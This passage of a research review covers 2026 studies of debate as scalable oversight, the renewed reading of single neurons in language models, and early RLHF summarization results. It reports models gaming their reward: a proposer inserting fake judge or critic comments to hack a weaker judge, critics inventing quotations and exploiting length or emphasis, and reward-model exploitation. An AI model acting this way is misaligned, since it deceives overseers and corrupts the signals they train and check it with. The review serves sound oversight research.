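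Debate can produce poor results when models have to defend assigned sides and the judge has no missing text to learn about. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used expert-level questions on which two models disagreed and one of them was right. Judges of an ordinary debate were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as chance. When the models instead looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their minds, accuracy was 62.1%. Cooperation therefore has a real advantage when models are trying to be helpful. But Jiang and colleagues concede that both methods are vulnerable to a dishonest model. They assume that the models mostly follow instructions and reason reliably, whereas debate was meant for supervisors who can't assume this.

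### People and weaker models as judges

Model judges are cheap substitutes for people, but a study from October 2026 casts doubt on using them this way. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The accuracy of people who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

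The rise within the debate group is statistically significant, but the study is weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, so even choosing again at random would have raised its accuracy. After the sessions the two groups, which had about 90 and 80 members judging from the percentages, were nine points apart. With groups that small, a gap of at least nine points would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Pooling several people's verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, raised final accuracy to 65.3%.

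Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that change could be chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefits of debate may not extend to weaker AI supervisors. "Weaker" here means weaker than the debaters, since most of these models knew far more about the topics than the human participants did. Claude Sonnet 4 was right much more often before the debate than people were after it. As Carro and colleagues suggest, debate seems to help most when it supplies information that the judge lacks, as it did in Khan's experiments with hidden stories and Elasky's with stronger critics.

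Gemma's result needs another explanation, since it had a lot to learn and got worse. It may be too weak to evaluate a much stronger model's arguments. If so, debate helps only when the gap between debater and judge is neither too small nor too large, and the upper limit is the one that matters for supervising very capable systems.

### Training against a weaker judge

*Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) replaces the human rater in RLHF with a model. The usual danger is *reward hacking*, in which the model being trained raises its score without doing the task better. When the score comes from a judge, this is called *judge hacking*.

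In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic could prevent reward hacking. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with fixed weights. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the test problems. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

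The team compared three kinds of training:

- In the *baseline*, a proposer writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour.
- In *debate*, a critic reads the solution and writes a short objection before the judge votes. If the proposer's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r, so with six votes out of eight the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model learns both roles.
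- With *true labels*, a program compares the final answer with the known correct one. This gives a rough upper limit, since the whole point of a judge is to manage without such labels.

At its best point, the baseline reached 72.6% accuracy on problems it had not trained on. Debate reached 74.7% and true labels 77.3%. Using the unrounded figures, debate therefore closed

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

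or about 45% of the gap between the baseline and true labels.

The two-point gain is small and matters less than what happened after accuracy peaked. The baseline's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, but debate stayed near its best accuracy. This is important because someone training a model on a task without known answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't know when to stop.

In the baseline, the proposer learned to hack the judge by inserting comments that pretended to come from the judge or from a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Over the run, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and the correlation between its verdicts and the truth fell steadily. With a critic, the correlation held up for much longer, and the proposer did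 not develop the same tricks, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Presumably a fake verdict is less useful when a critic who would lose by it can comment, but Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why debate helped.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The team pooled four debate runs with different settings and compared them with three baseline runs and a single run on true labels. It estimates a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is too confident because the calculation counts several attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate also trained more slowly, because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable and only half of each batch trained the proposer. This could itself delay hacking, so a baseline slowed by the same amount would be a useful check.

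A further experiment makes it less likely that speed is the whole explanation. The team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. This judge stayed reliable longest when the proposer could rebut the critique, less long with a critique alone, and least long with neither. With the rebuttal, accuracy almost matched what the normal judge had achieved with a critique alone. Rebuttals had not helped with the normal judge, just as Elasky's had not helped at answer time. A rebuttal may be worth adding only when the judge is too weak to work out the matter without it.

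The team also instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it did, though sometimes clumsily, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". It soon learned during training to ignore the instruction, with or without a critic, because solving the problem earned more reward. This is a mild test, because an instruction is much easier to override than a learned dishonest habit.

### Critics that hack the judge

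Debate training looked much worse in the team's preliminary runs, which had no limit on the length of critiques. The critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to side with whichever side wrote more. The proposer learns little when the judge rejects nearly everything, because training compares the rewards of different attempts and a correct solution then gets hardly more reward than a wrong one.

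The team reversed this failure with one design change, a word limit for the critic. It tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, told the critic the limit and deducted points in proportion to the excess. All three limits led to similar accuracy and produced the positive results described above. If the team had stopped after the first runs, it could have reported that training a critic merely produces judge hacking, which was true of that implementation but not of debate training in general. Model judges' preference for longer arguments, which caused the failure, was already well known. Khan and colleagues had limited their debates to 900 words in total two years earlier because of it.

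The 150-word limit applies to honest critics as well as dishonest ones. A critic can point to a wrong step in a competition problem within that limit, but a subtle error may take longer to explain. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a serious drawback and think that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless something restrains the players. The problem is likely to get worse with larger tasks. Explaining a flaw in a week's worth of research could easily take more than 150 words, and people would most want a critic for that kind of work.

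Word limits also address only one of the judge's weaknesses. When limited to 150 words, the critic turned to bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game again. The critic facing the weakened judge invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Even telling the critic to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because it got no reward for conceding.

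Wells and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in an experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent with their own. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on easier mathematics problems, with a weaker Llama model as one of the judges. The proposer's answers became more accurate, and with the weaker judge they improved more than without a critic. But the critic learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution in the first and denounce it in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply.

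Accuracy rose while the judge got worse, which can happen if the judge still approves correct solutions more often than wrong ones. If it approves 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but being correct still quadruples the proposer's chance of a reward, so training continues to favour correct answers. Someone who wants only the proposer's answers might therefore accept a dishonest critic. But training stops favouring correct answers as soon as the critic wins equally often against correct and wrong solutions, and without known answers nobody would notice. The results come from a single random seed, and the model had already mastered most of the problems, so Wells and colleagues limited the length of its reasoning to weaken it.

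Teaching a critic to be both persuasive and right is also hard. Kenton and colleagues trained one using the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the critic's arguments changed them too rarely. This fits the second half of Elasky's condition, since a critic's knowledge is useful only if the judge responds to it, and a judge that never changes its verdict could limit what debate training achieves.

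### Does the critic need training?

Training runs are expensive, so Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a cheaper way to compare versions of debate. They used *best-of-n* selection, in which a model writes n answers and keeps the one that the judge rates highest. As n grows, the selected answers increasingly reflect what the judge rewards, somewhat as they would under training, but the model's weights don't change. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. Each question therefore required more than 52,000 texts and cost about $500. The main experiment covered only 28 questions, on programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs in Lean.

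On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's rating alone yielded solutions that were more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal further improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on the proofs, where letting the proposer think longer helped more than debate.

Selecting the best critiques as well made almost no difference. If that held in general, it would be a problem for debate, whose proponents expect two opponents to improve against each other, because a fixed critic would do just as well and could not learn to hack the judge. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that training against a fixed critic did no better than the baseline.

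The two findings may be compatible. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions puts limited pressure on a critic, while a long training run lets the proposer discover tricks that work against the same critic on every problem. Gould and colleagues point out that their method can't detect such general tricks, and that their data were too noisy to rule out a small benefit from better critiques. They rightly present their null result as covering only light optimisation on a few questions. A full training run that compares a fixed critic with a learning one, under the same word limit, would be a much better test.

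### Which version of debate has revived

The training method proposed in 2018 has been revived in a reduced form, in which a proposer and a critic who gains when the proposer fails have a short exchange before a weaker judge. Its clearest success is on mathematics problems with a single checkable answer, and it depends on a word limit and a judge not much weaker than the model it supervises. Debate used at answer time, rather than in training, has worked with human and model judges on questions about stories hidden from the judge. An unrewarded critic has also helped model judges with code and grid puzzles, though only in the stronger pairings. Debate with assigned sides has not been revived for hard expert questions, nor has the hope of checking very long arguments by following one branch at a time.

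The 2026 training experiments covered only tasks with checkable answers, not tasks such as judging a research plan, summarising a long record or weighing competing values. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the debate runs, not to reward them, so they could apply the same training to research plans, but they would have no simple way to tell whether the plans were getting better or only more convincing. They expect judges to find it harder on such tasks to distinguish sound reasoning from flattering or plausible arguments, because fewer disputes can be settled by identifying a step that is simply wrong.

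Even in mathematics, the experiments measured whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was honest. A proposer could be rewarded for reaching the correct answer through a bad argument. That is tolerable when the answer is a number, but the value of a research plan lies mostly in its reasoning. An intermediate test could use tasks that experts can settle slowly and at some expense, such as finding a deliberately planted flaw in an experiment. Researchers could keep the experts' answers out of training and use them to check whether the judge had been fooled.

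## Reading single neurons: dismissed, then taken up again

In a debate, the judge's only evidence is what the models say. Researchers in *interpretability* look for evidence inside the model, in the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. If they could read those numbers, they might be able to tell whether the model reached its answer by sound reasoning or by a trick.

The single neuron is the natural unit to read. In the 2010s several groups found neurons in image models that responded to recognisable things, such as faces. Between 2020 and 2023 much of the field decided that neurons were too muddled to read one at a time, and began training second networks to extract cleaner units. In 2026 researchers at three organisations reported that neurons are far more readable than this judgment implied. Some of the change comes from better-designed models, and much of the rest comes from which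 numbers people measured and what they counted as a readable neuron.

### What a neuron is in a language model

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads these numbers and adds to them. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, while the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. The MLP is a network with one hidden layer, like the one that solves XOR but much wider, and its hidden units are the model's neurons.

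If x is the token's list of numbers, then in a simple MLP neuron i computes an *activation*

hᵢ = σ(uᵢ · x)

where uᵢ holds the neuron's input weights and σ is a nonlinear function such as the rectified linear unit. A last step, the *down projection*, combines the activations into the MLP's output:

m = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ

Each wᵢ is a fixed list of numbers, and its neuron always adds some multiple of that list to the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-weight model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, but the output m has only 4,096 numbers.

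### Why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues examined InceptionV1, a Google image model from 2014. One of its neurons responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic* because it appears to respond to several unrelated things. Somebody who sees it fire can't tell whether the model has detected a cat or a car.

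The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two neurons that represent five concepts, each as a different combination of the two activations. The concepts can be drawn as five arrows in a plane, 72° apart. The cosine of 72° is about 0.31, so a reading of one concept also picks up about 31% of a neighbouring one. This does little harm if the two rarely occur together. More neurons leave room for many more concepts, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Anthropic researchers trained a tiny model with 30 neurons to store 400 features, and when the features were rare, it stored more than 30 of them.

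If large models work this way, which concepts share a neuron is close to arbitrary, and reading neurons one by one is hopeless. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one explanation for it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts along directions diagonal to the neurons' axes. Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though the layer has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

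Attempts to explain neurons automatically also went badly. In 2023 a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe each neuron of an older model, GPT-2 XL, from passages that activated it. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the team scored the predictions. By the loosest measure, only about 1.7% of the neurons had a good explanation. The same year, for *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it.

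Anthropic's alternative was the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a longer list of mostly inactive features. As Chris Potts of Stanford University explains in *Methodological disaster zone*, the method assumes that a network stores at least some of its concepts as directions that may overlap. An SAE computes features f from activations x, and then an approximation x̂ of the original activations from those features:

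f = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂f + b

In the classic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ)

The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises having many features active at once. The sparse autoencoder in *Towards Monosemanticity* decomposed the activity of 512 neurons into about 4,000 features, and the median interpretability rating rose from 0 for neurons to 12 for features. Anthropic said the next main obstacle to understanding large models was "engineering rather than science".

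SAEs had problems of their own. Their reconstruction is never exact, which leaves an error term that nobody can interpret. A broad feature may split into narrower ones, or stop firing on examples that a narrower feature has taken over. Shafran, Geiger and Geva report in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* that SAEs also often do poorly when researchers test whether changing a feature changes the model's behaviour as expected, so although the features looked meaningful, it was less clear that the model used them in its computation.

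### Comparisons that left the neurons out

Researchers kept using what they thought were neurons as a baseline for SAEs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, m, rather than the activations, h. Each number in m is a weighted sum over every neuron in the layer, not the activation of a single neuron.

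The team, from Stanford and the research organisation Transluce, looked for *circuits*, small sets of units that are enough to produce a behaviour, in this case subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 sentence pairs to score how much every unit in Llama 3.1 8B influenced the choice. They kept the highest-scoring units, fixed all the others at their average values, and tested the result on 40 new pairs.

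*Faithfulness* measures how much of the behaviour survives. Let g be the strength of the model's preference for the right verb. Then

faithfulness = (g(circuit) − g(nothing)) / (g(whole model) − g(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every unit is fixed at its average. If the preference is 4.0 in the whole model, 0.2 with everything fixed and 3.9 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is 3.7/3.8, or about 97%. A second measure, *completeness*, reverses the test by fixing the circuit and leaving everything else alone. It should be close to zero, because otherwise some other part of the model can do the same job.

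Circuits made of activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, because one active neuron can make many output units active. For example, if only the first of two neurons is active, so that h = (3, 0), and its output weights are (0.7, 0.7), the output is (2.1, 2.1). One active neuron then looks like two active units, and in Llama it can look like thousands.

The activations also have a *privileged basis*: the choice of axes matters because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The rectified linear unit turns (3, −3) into (3, 0). But rotating (3, −3) by 45° first gives (4.2, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −3) again. Training can therefore favour lining up useful concepts with individual neurons. The coordinates of m are not privileged in this way, because one could rotate them all and undo the rotation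 in the parts of the model that read them, with almost no effect on the model's behaviour.

Switching to activations still left SAEs slightly ahead. The rest of the gap came from the method used to score influence. The usual method, *integrated gradients*, changes a unit's activation step by step from its value in one sentence to its value in the other, and averages the effect of a tiny further change at each step. This average is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used *RelP*, which freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at the values they took on that sentence and computes the influences in a single backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, while SAE circuits improved little or not at all.

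The comparison with MLP outputs therefore could not have shown that neurons were worse than SAE features. A positive control, such as a model in which a single known neuron produces the behavior, would probably have exposed the mistake. But the mistake does not explain why researchers first gave up on neurons, because *Towards Monosemanticity* had studied the real activations. The faulty baseline came later and helped sustain the verdict against neurons by making them look about a hundred times worse than they were.

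A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their program found 257 important neurons, and they picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that Anthropic researchers had found in another model using a trained replacement for its MLPs. Suppressing the "Texas" group made Llama name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. This is strong evidence that some neurons have clear functions, but much weaker evidence about the 234 neurons that the team did not pick.

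### A second look at InceptionV1

Nick Cammarata helped write *Zoom In* and started OpenAI's project on explaining neurons. In October 2026, when he was at the interpretability company Goodfire, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread their own evidence. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

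*Zoom In* introduced superposition with a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. The researchers inferred that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. The circuit was the only one of its kind in the paper and, he writes, "the only one I ever saw".

He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of them were in the new version. Because the number of neurons had not changed, this is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons had made them hard to interpret.

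The superposition hypothesis also predicts that a smaller network should mix more unrelated things. But when Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, he found that one neuron in a small network covered many kinds of car, while large networks had separate neurons for particular kinds. When he retrained the old architecture, its late layers were still messy, so the 2020 observation was real. But the neurons seemed to have expanded to cover related things rather than a random mix.

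He sees the same pattern in language models and calls it *recursive generalisation*. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A rater who saw only the end of this process might well list two unrelated meanings for the neuron.

The essay is informal, and its author largely decided what counted as easy to interpret. The experiment on architecture is still persuasive, because generous marking is unlikely to explain a difference between almost none and almost all. How far the result applies to language models is a separate question.

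### How many neurons have one main job?

For Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, and Cammarata judges the two sides separately. Neurons in most recent models multiply two sums together, so an activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. A positive activation adds the neuron's list wᵢ to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it.

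The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The first is the share of neurons in a 2019 model whose descriptions let GPT-4 predict their activations well. The second is a preliminary estimate of the share of poles that have a single purpose, made with better tools on a much newer model. A neuron with one purpose on each side would count as two single-purpose poles in the second figure, but might be left out of the first if its description missed one side. Cammarata warns that the estimate depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as "one thing". A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to steam engines and other voyages.

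The next month, Goodfire published firmer numbers in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Such a model divides each MLP into many small ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%.

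A 2.9% rise in loss is small but not negligible. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated in 2020 that loss falls with roughly the 0.05 power of the computation used in training. If so, training with a little over half the computation would raise loss by about the same amount. Someone who ignores the weak activations is therefore studying a slightly worse model than the real one.

The team then used AI agents to write a description of each neuron, and tested the descriptions in several ways:

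- Another model used the description to tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A model guessed the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these guesses in place of the real values repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the damage that could be repaired.
- The agents wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

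The detection test is the easiest to pass. A description that said only "American states" would do well for a neuron that fires on Colorado, because random text seldom mentions any state. Telling Colorado from Utah would be harder. The 73% figure is better evidence, because it depends on getting the strength of the activations right and on whether the model can use the result. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single role or one that matters far more than the rest. But they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and their descriptions work best for the strongest activations.

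### Judging neurons by what they add

Most earlier work focused on what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, also looked at what a neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires in a passage about password cracking and in another about the Gospels. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it adds the word "John", first for a program called John the Ripper and then for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

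Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also addressed two other reasons for avoiding neurons. Researchers had thought that concepts are represented differently from layer to layer, but a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when Shone and Dunlap moved it to most other layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

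The 1% figure is relevant to a narrower question than the one about the cat-and-car neuron. A neuron that adds "John" on two very different subjects does one thing, which helps explain how the model picks its next word. The neuron is less useful for detecting password cracking, because it would also activate during discussions of the Bible.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested such uses. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. A company that knows what it is looking for and has examples should therefore probably train a classifier,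 but neurons are more attractive when there are no labelled examples because the problem is still unknown.

### Objections to the new results

Goodfire's figure for weak activations comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported the same kind of measurement for 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted the neurons that had to stay on. In all four families of ordinary, or *dense*, models, the share of neurons needed fell as models grew. In Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed for each token rose.

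| Family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's own figure also looks less striking once the model's shared expert is counted. Tigges and colleagues left this expert, which processes every token, untouched and did not include it in the 7.8% of neurons they kept. With it included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same loss.

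These measurements undermine the idea that large models are sparse enough for a person to read in full. They don't show that any given neuron is hard to interpret, since a token could need 286,000 neurons that each have one clear job. Explaining one behaviour doesn't require all of them either, as the 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement show. The number matters most to someone who wants to rule out dangerous activity anywhere in the model, because any neuron they leave out could be part of it. inneratom-ai is planning a study to test the 90% estimate.

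Another objection is that what a neuron appears to mean can depend on the text researchers test it on. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that neurons in BERT, an early language model, could seem to mean one thing in one dataset and something else in another. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another LessWrong post (testingthewaters, 2026), argues that the point of interpretability is to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. It proposes testing Goodfire's methods on nonsense, on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts written to get round its safety training. It also proposes checking whether an explanation of the neurons predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. This is a fair demand, because a neuron with a tidy description on ordinary web text might do something else in the cases that worry safety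 researchers.

A plausible description can also be worthless. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several interpretability methods, including SAEs, can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Neuron descriptions also need to be checked against random networks. Goodfire's tests on new text offer some protection because they require a description to predict something, and the team also compared neurons with random directions.

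Others made more general criticisms in the news report on Cammarata's essay. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Potts's criticism was fair in October but is weaker now that Goodfire has published its tests. Hilton's is consistent with everything Goodfire found, because knowing what most of the parts do is far from knowing how hundreds of thousands of them work together.

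Success at reading neurons may also matter less than it once did. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of breaking models down into readable components. The team now focuses on work that could help safety within about 18 months, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Reading neurons could help with that, but researchers would have to weigh it against using tools that aren't meant to explain the whole model.

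### Was the verdict premature?

The dismissal was partly right, because researchers could not make sense of most neurons in several models with the tools of the time. The late layers of the original InceptionV1 are hard to read, and Cammarata found the same when he retrained them. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reported that neurons in AlexNet, the 2012 image network, give less complete and less understandable explanations than *principal components*, the directions in which activations vary most. Nobody has shown that the neurons of the one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity* were readable.

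It was premature to conclude that neurons in general were the wrong units, and that anyone who wanted to understand a network had to untangle it first. That conclusion covered models nobody had examined yet, and much of the case for it rested on superposition, an explanation whose best-known example in a real network was a single circuit. Researchers did find polysemantic neurons in many other models, but they mostly judged them by the text that made them fire. Because they kept repeating one measurement, they explored the question less deeply than the number of papers suggests.

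It is now well established that circuits built from neurons can be as small and faithful as circuits built from SAE features, at least on simple tasks, and that some single neurons have a clear function that researchers can confirm by changing them. Researchers still dispute what share of neurons in a large model are like this and how much superposition remains. Learned features still score higher than neurons on standard tests of interpretability, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) acknowledges. But the paper also finds that many features of transcoders, which are wider, sparser replacements for an MLP layer, are "neurons in disguise", which complicates the comparison.

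The 2026 work counts as a revival because it keeps the essential part of the old method, reading the units the network itself computes with. Turning to SAEs in 2023 was a reasonable bet, since they produced readable features when almost nothing else did. Dropping real neurons from the comparisons was harder to justify, because neurons need no extra training and any of the later SAE studies could have included them for very little money.

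## Other alignment methods first tried with weak models

Early attempts to read neurons struggled partly because of the models rather than the method. Researchers also proposed four other alignment methods before they had models or algorithms strong enough to test them properly. For each one, it matters who called the method a failure, what changed afterwards, and whether the version that later worked was still the same method.

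### Summaries from human feedback

RLHF is now a standard part of training chatbots, but one of its first trials on language models had awkward results. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it at OpenAI to GPT-2, a model with 774 million weights. Paid labellers read four outputs and picked the best. A *reward model* learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then pushed GPT-2 towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. To keep the text natural, the full reward included a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

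R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here r is the reward model's score for output y on input x, and π and ρ are the probabilities that the trained model and the original model give to that output. For summaries of Reddit posts, β was 0.03. A summary that training had made 100 times more likely lost 0.03 × ln 100, or about 0.14, on a scale where scores for the original model's outputs had a standard deviation of 1.

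The method worked for style. After 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model's story continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% for vivid text. The method worked less well for summaries, where the model mostly learned to copy. After 60,000 labels, it copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles.

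On Reddit posts, labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time, though they slightly preferred the output of a program that repeated the first three sentences. Labellers were instructed to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Copying is also quick to check, which helps labellers who are working fast. When choosing one of four summaries, labellers agreed with researchers less than half of the time, while researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

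Ziegler and colleagues called their results "mixed" and blamed the quality of the labels. They had collected labels continuously during training, so a careless labeller's answers could reach the reward model before anyone noticed. They planned to collect labels in batches instead. Their criticism was of this one implementation, and they still argued that the method was important for both capability and safety.

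A year later, a team with six of the same eight researchers changed several things at once and got much better results (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*).

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 774 million weights | 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights |
| Labels | 60,000 choices among four, collected during training | 64,832 choices between two, collected in batches |
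| Contact with labellers | Through a contractor, with instructions and about 100 examples | Training, a shared chat room and regular feedback |
| Agreement with researchers | Under half (25% by chance) | 77% (50% by chance) |
| Starting point | Usually the original language model | A model already trained on human-written summaries |
| Preferred to human-written summaries of Reddit posts | 96% | 61% for the smaller model, about 70% for the larger |

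The apparent decline in the last row is misleading because the 96% came from labellers who rewarded copying, while the later figures came from labellers who agreed with the researchers as often as the researchers agreed with one another. It is more useful to compare RLHF with ordinary training on human-written summaries. A model trained that way beat the human-written summaries only 43% of the time, despite having ten times as many weights as the smaller RLHF model. Some of RLHF's advantage came from longer summaries, but the larger RLHF model still won about 65% of the time after a correction for length. It also copied slightly less than a model of the same size without RLHF.

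Scale probably explains only part of the improvement, since the smaller model of 2020 was less than twice the size of GPT-2. The 2019 team had also tried starting from a model trained on human-written summaries. That version copied whole sentences from Reddit posts only 6% of the time, but only 11 of the 30 summaries the researchers checked were accurate, against 26 for the version that mostly copied. It often swapped names or merged sentences that did not belong together. The change of starting point therefore probably reduced the copying, while accurate paraphrase needed better models, better labels or both. Stiennon and colleagues did not test the changes separately.

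The team also didn't test whether spending the same money on thousands of hours of labellers writing good summaries would have helped as much. The reward model was still easy to exploit. When the team optimised hard against an earlier version, summaries first improved and then got worse, until people tended to like higher-scoring summaries less.

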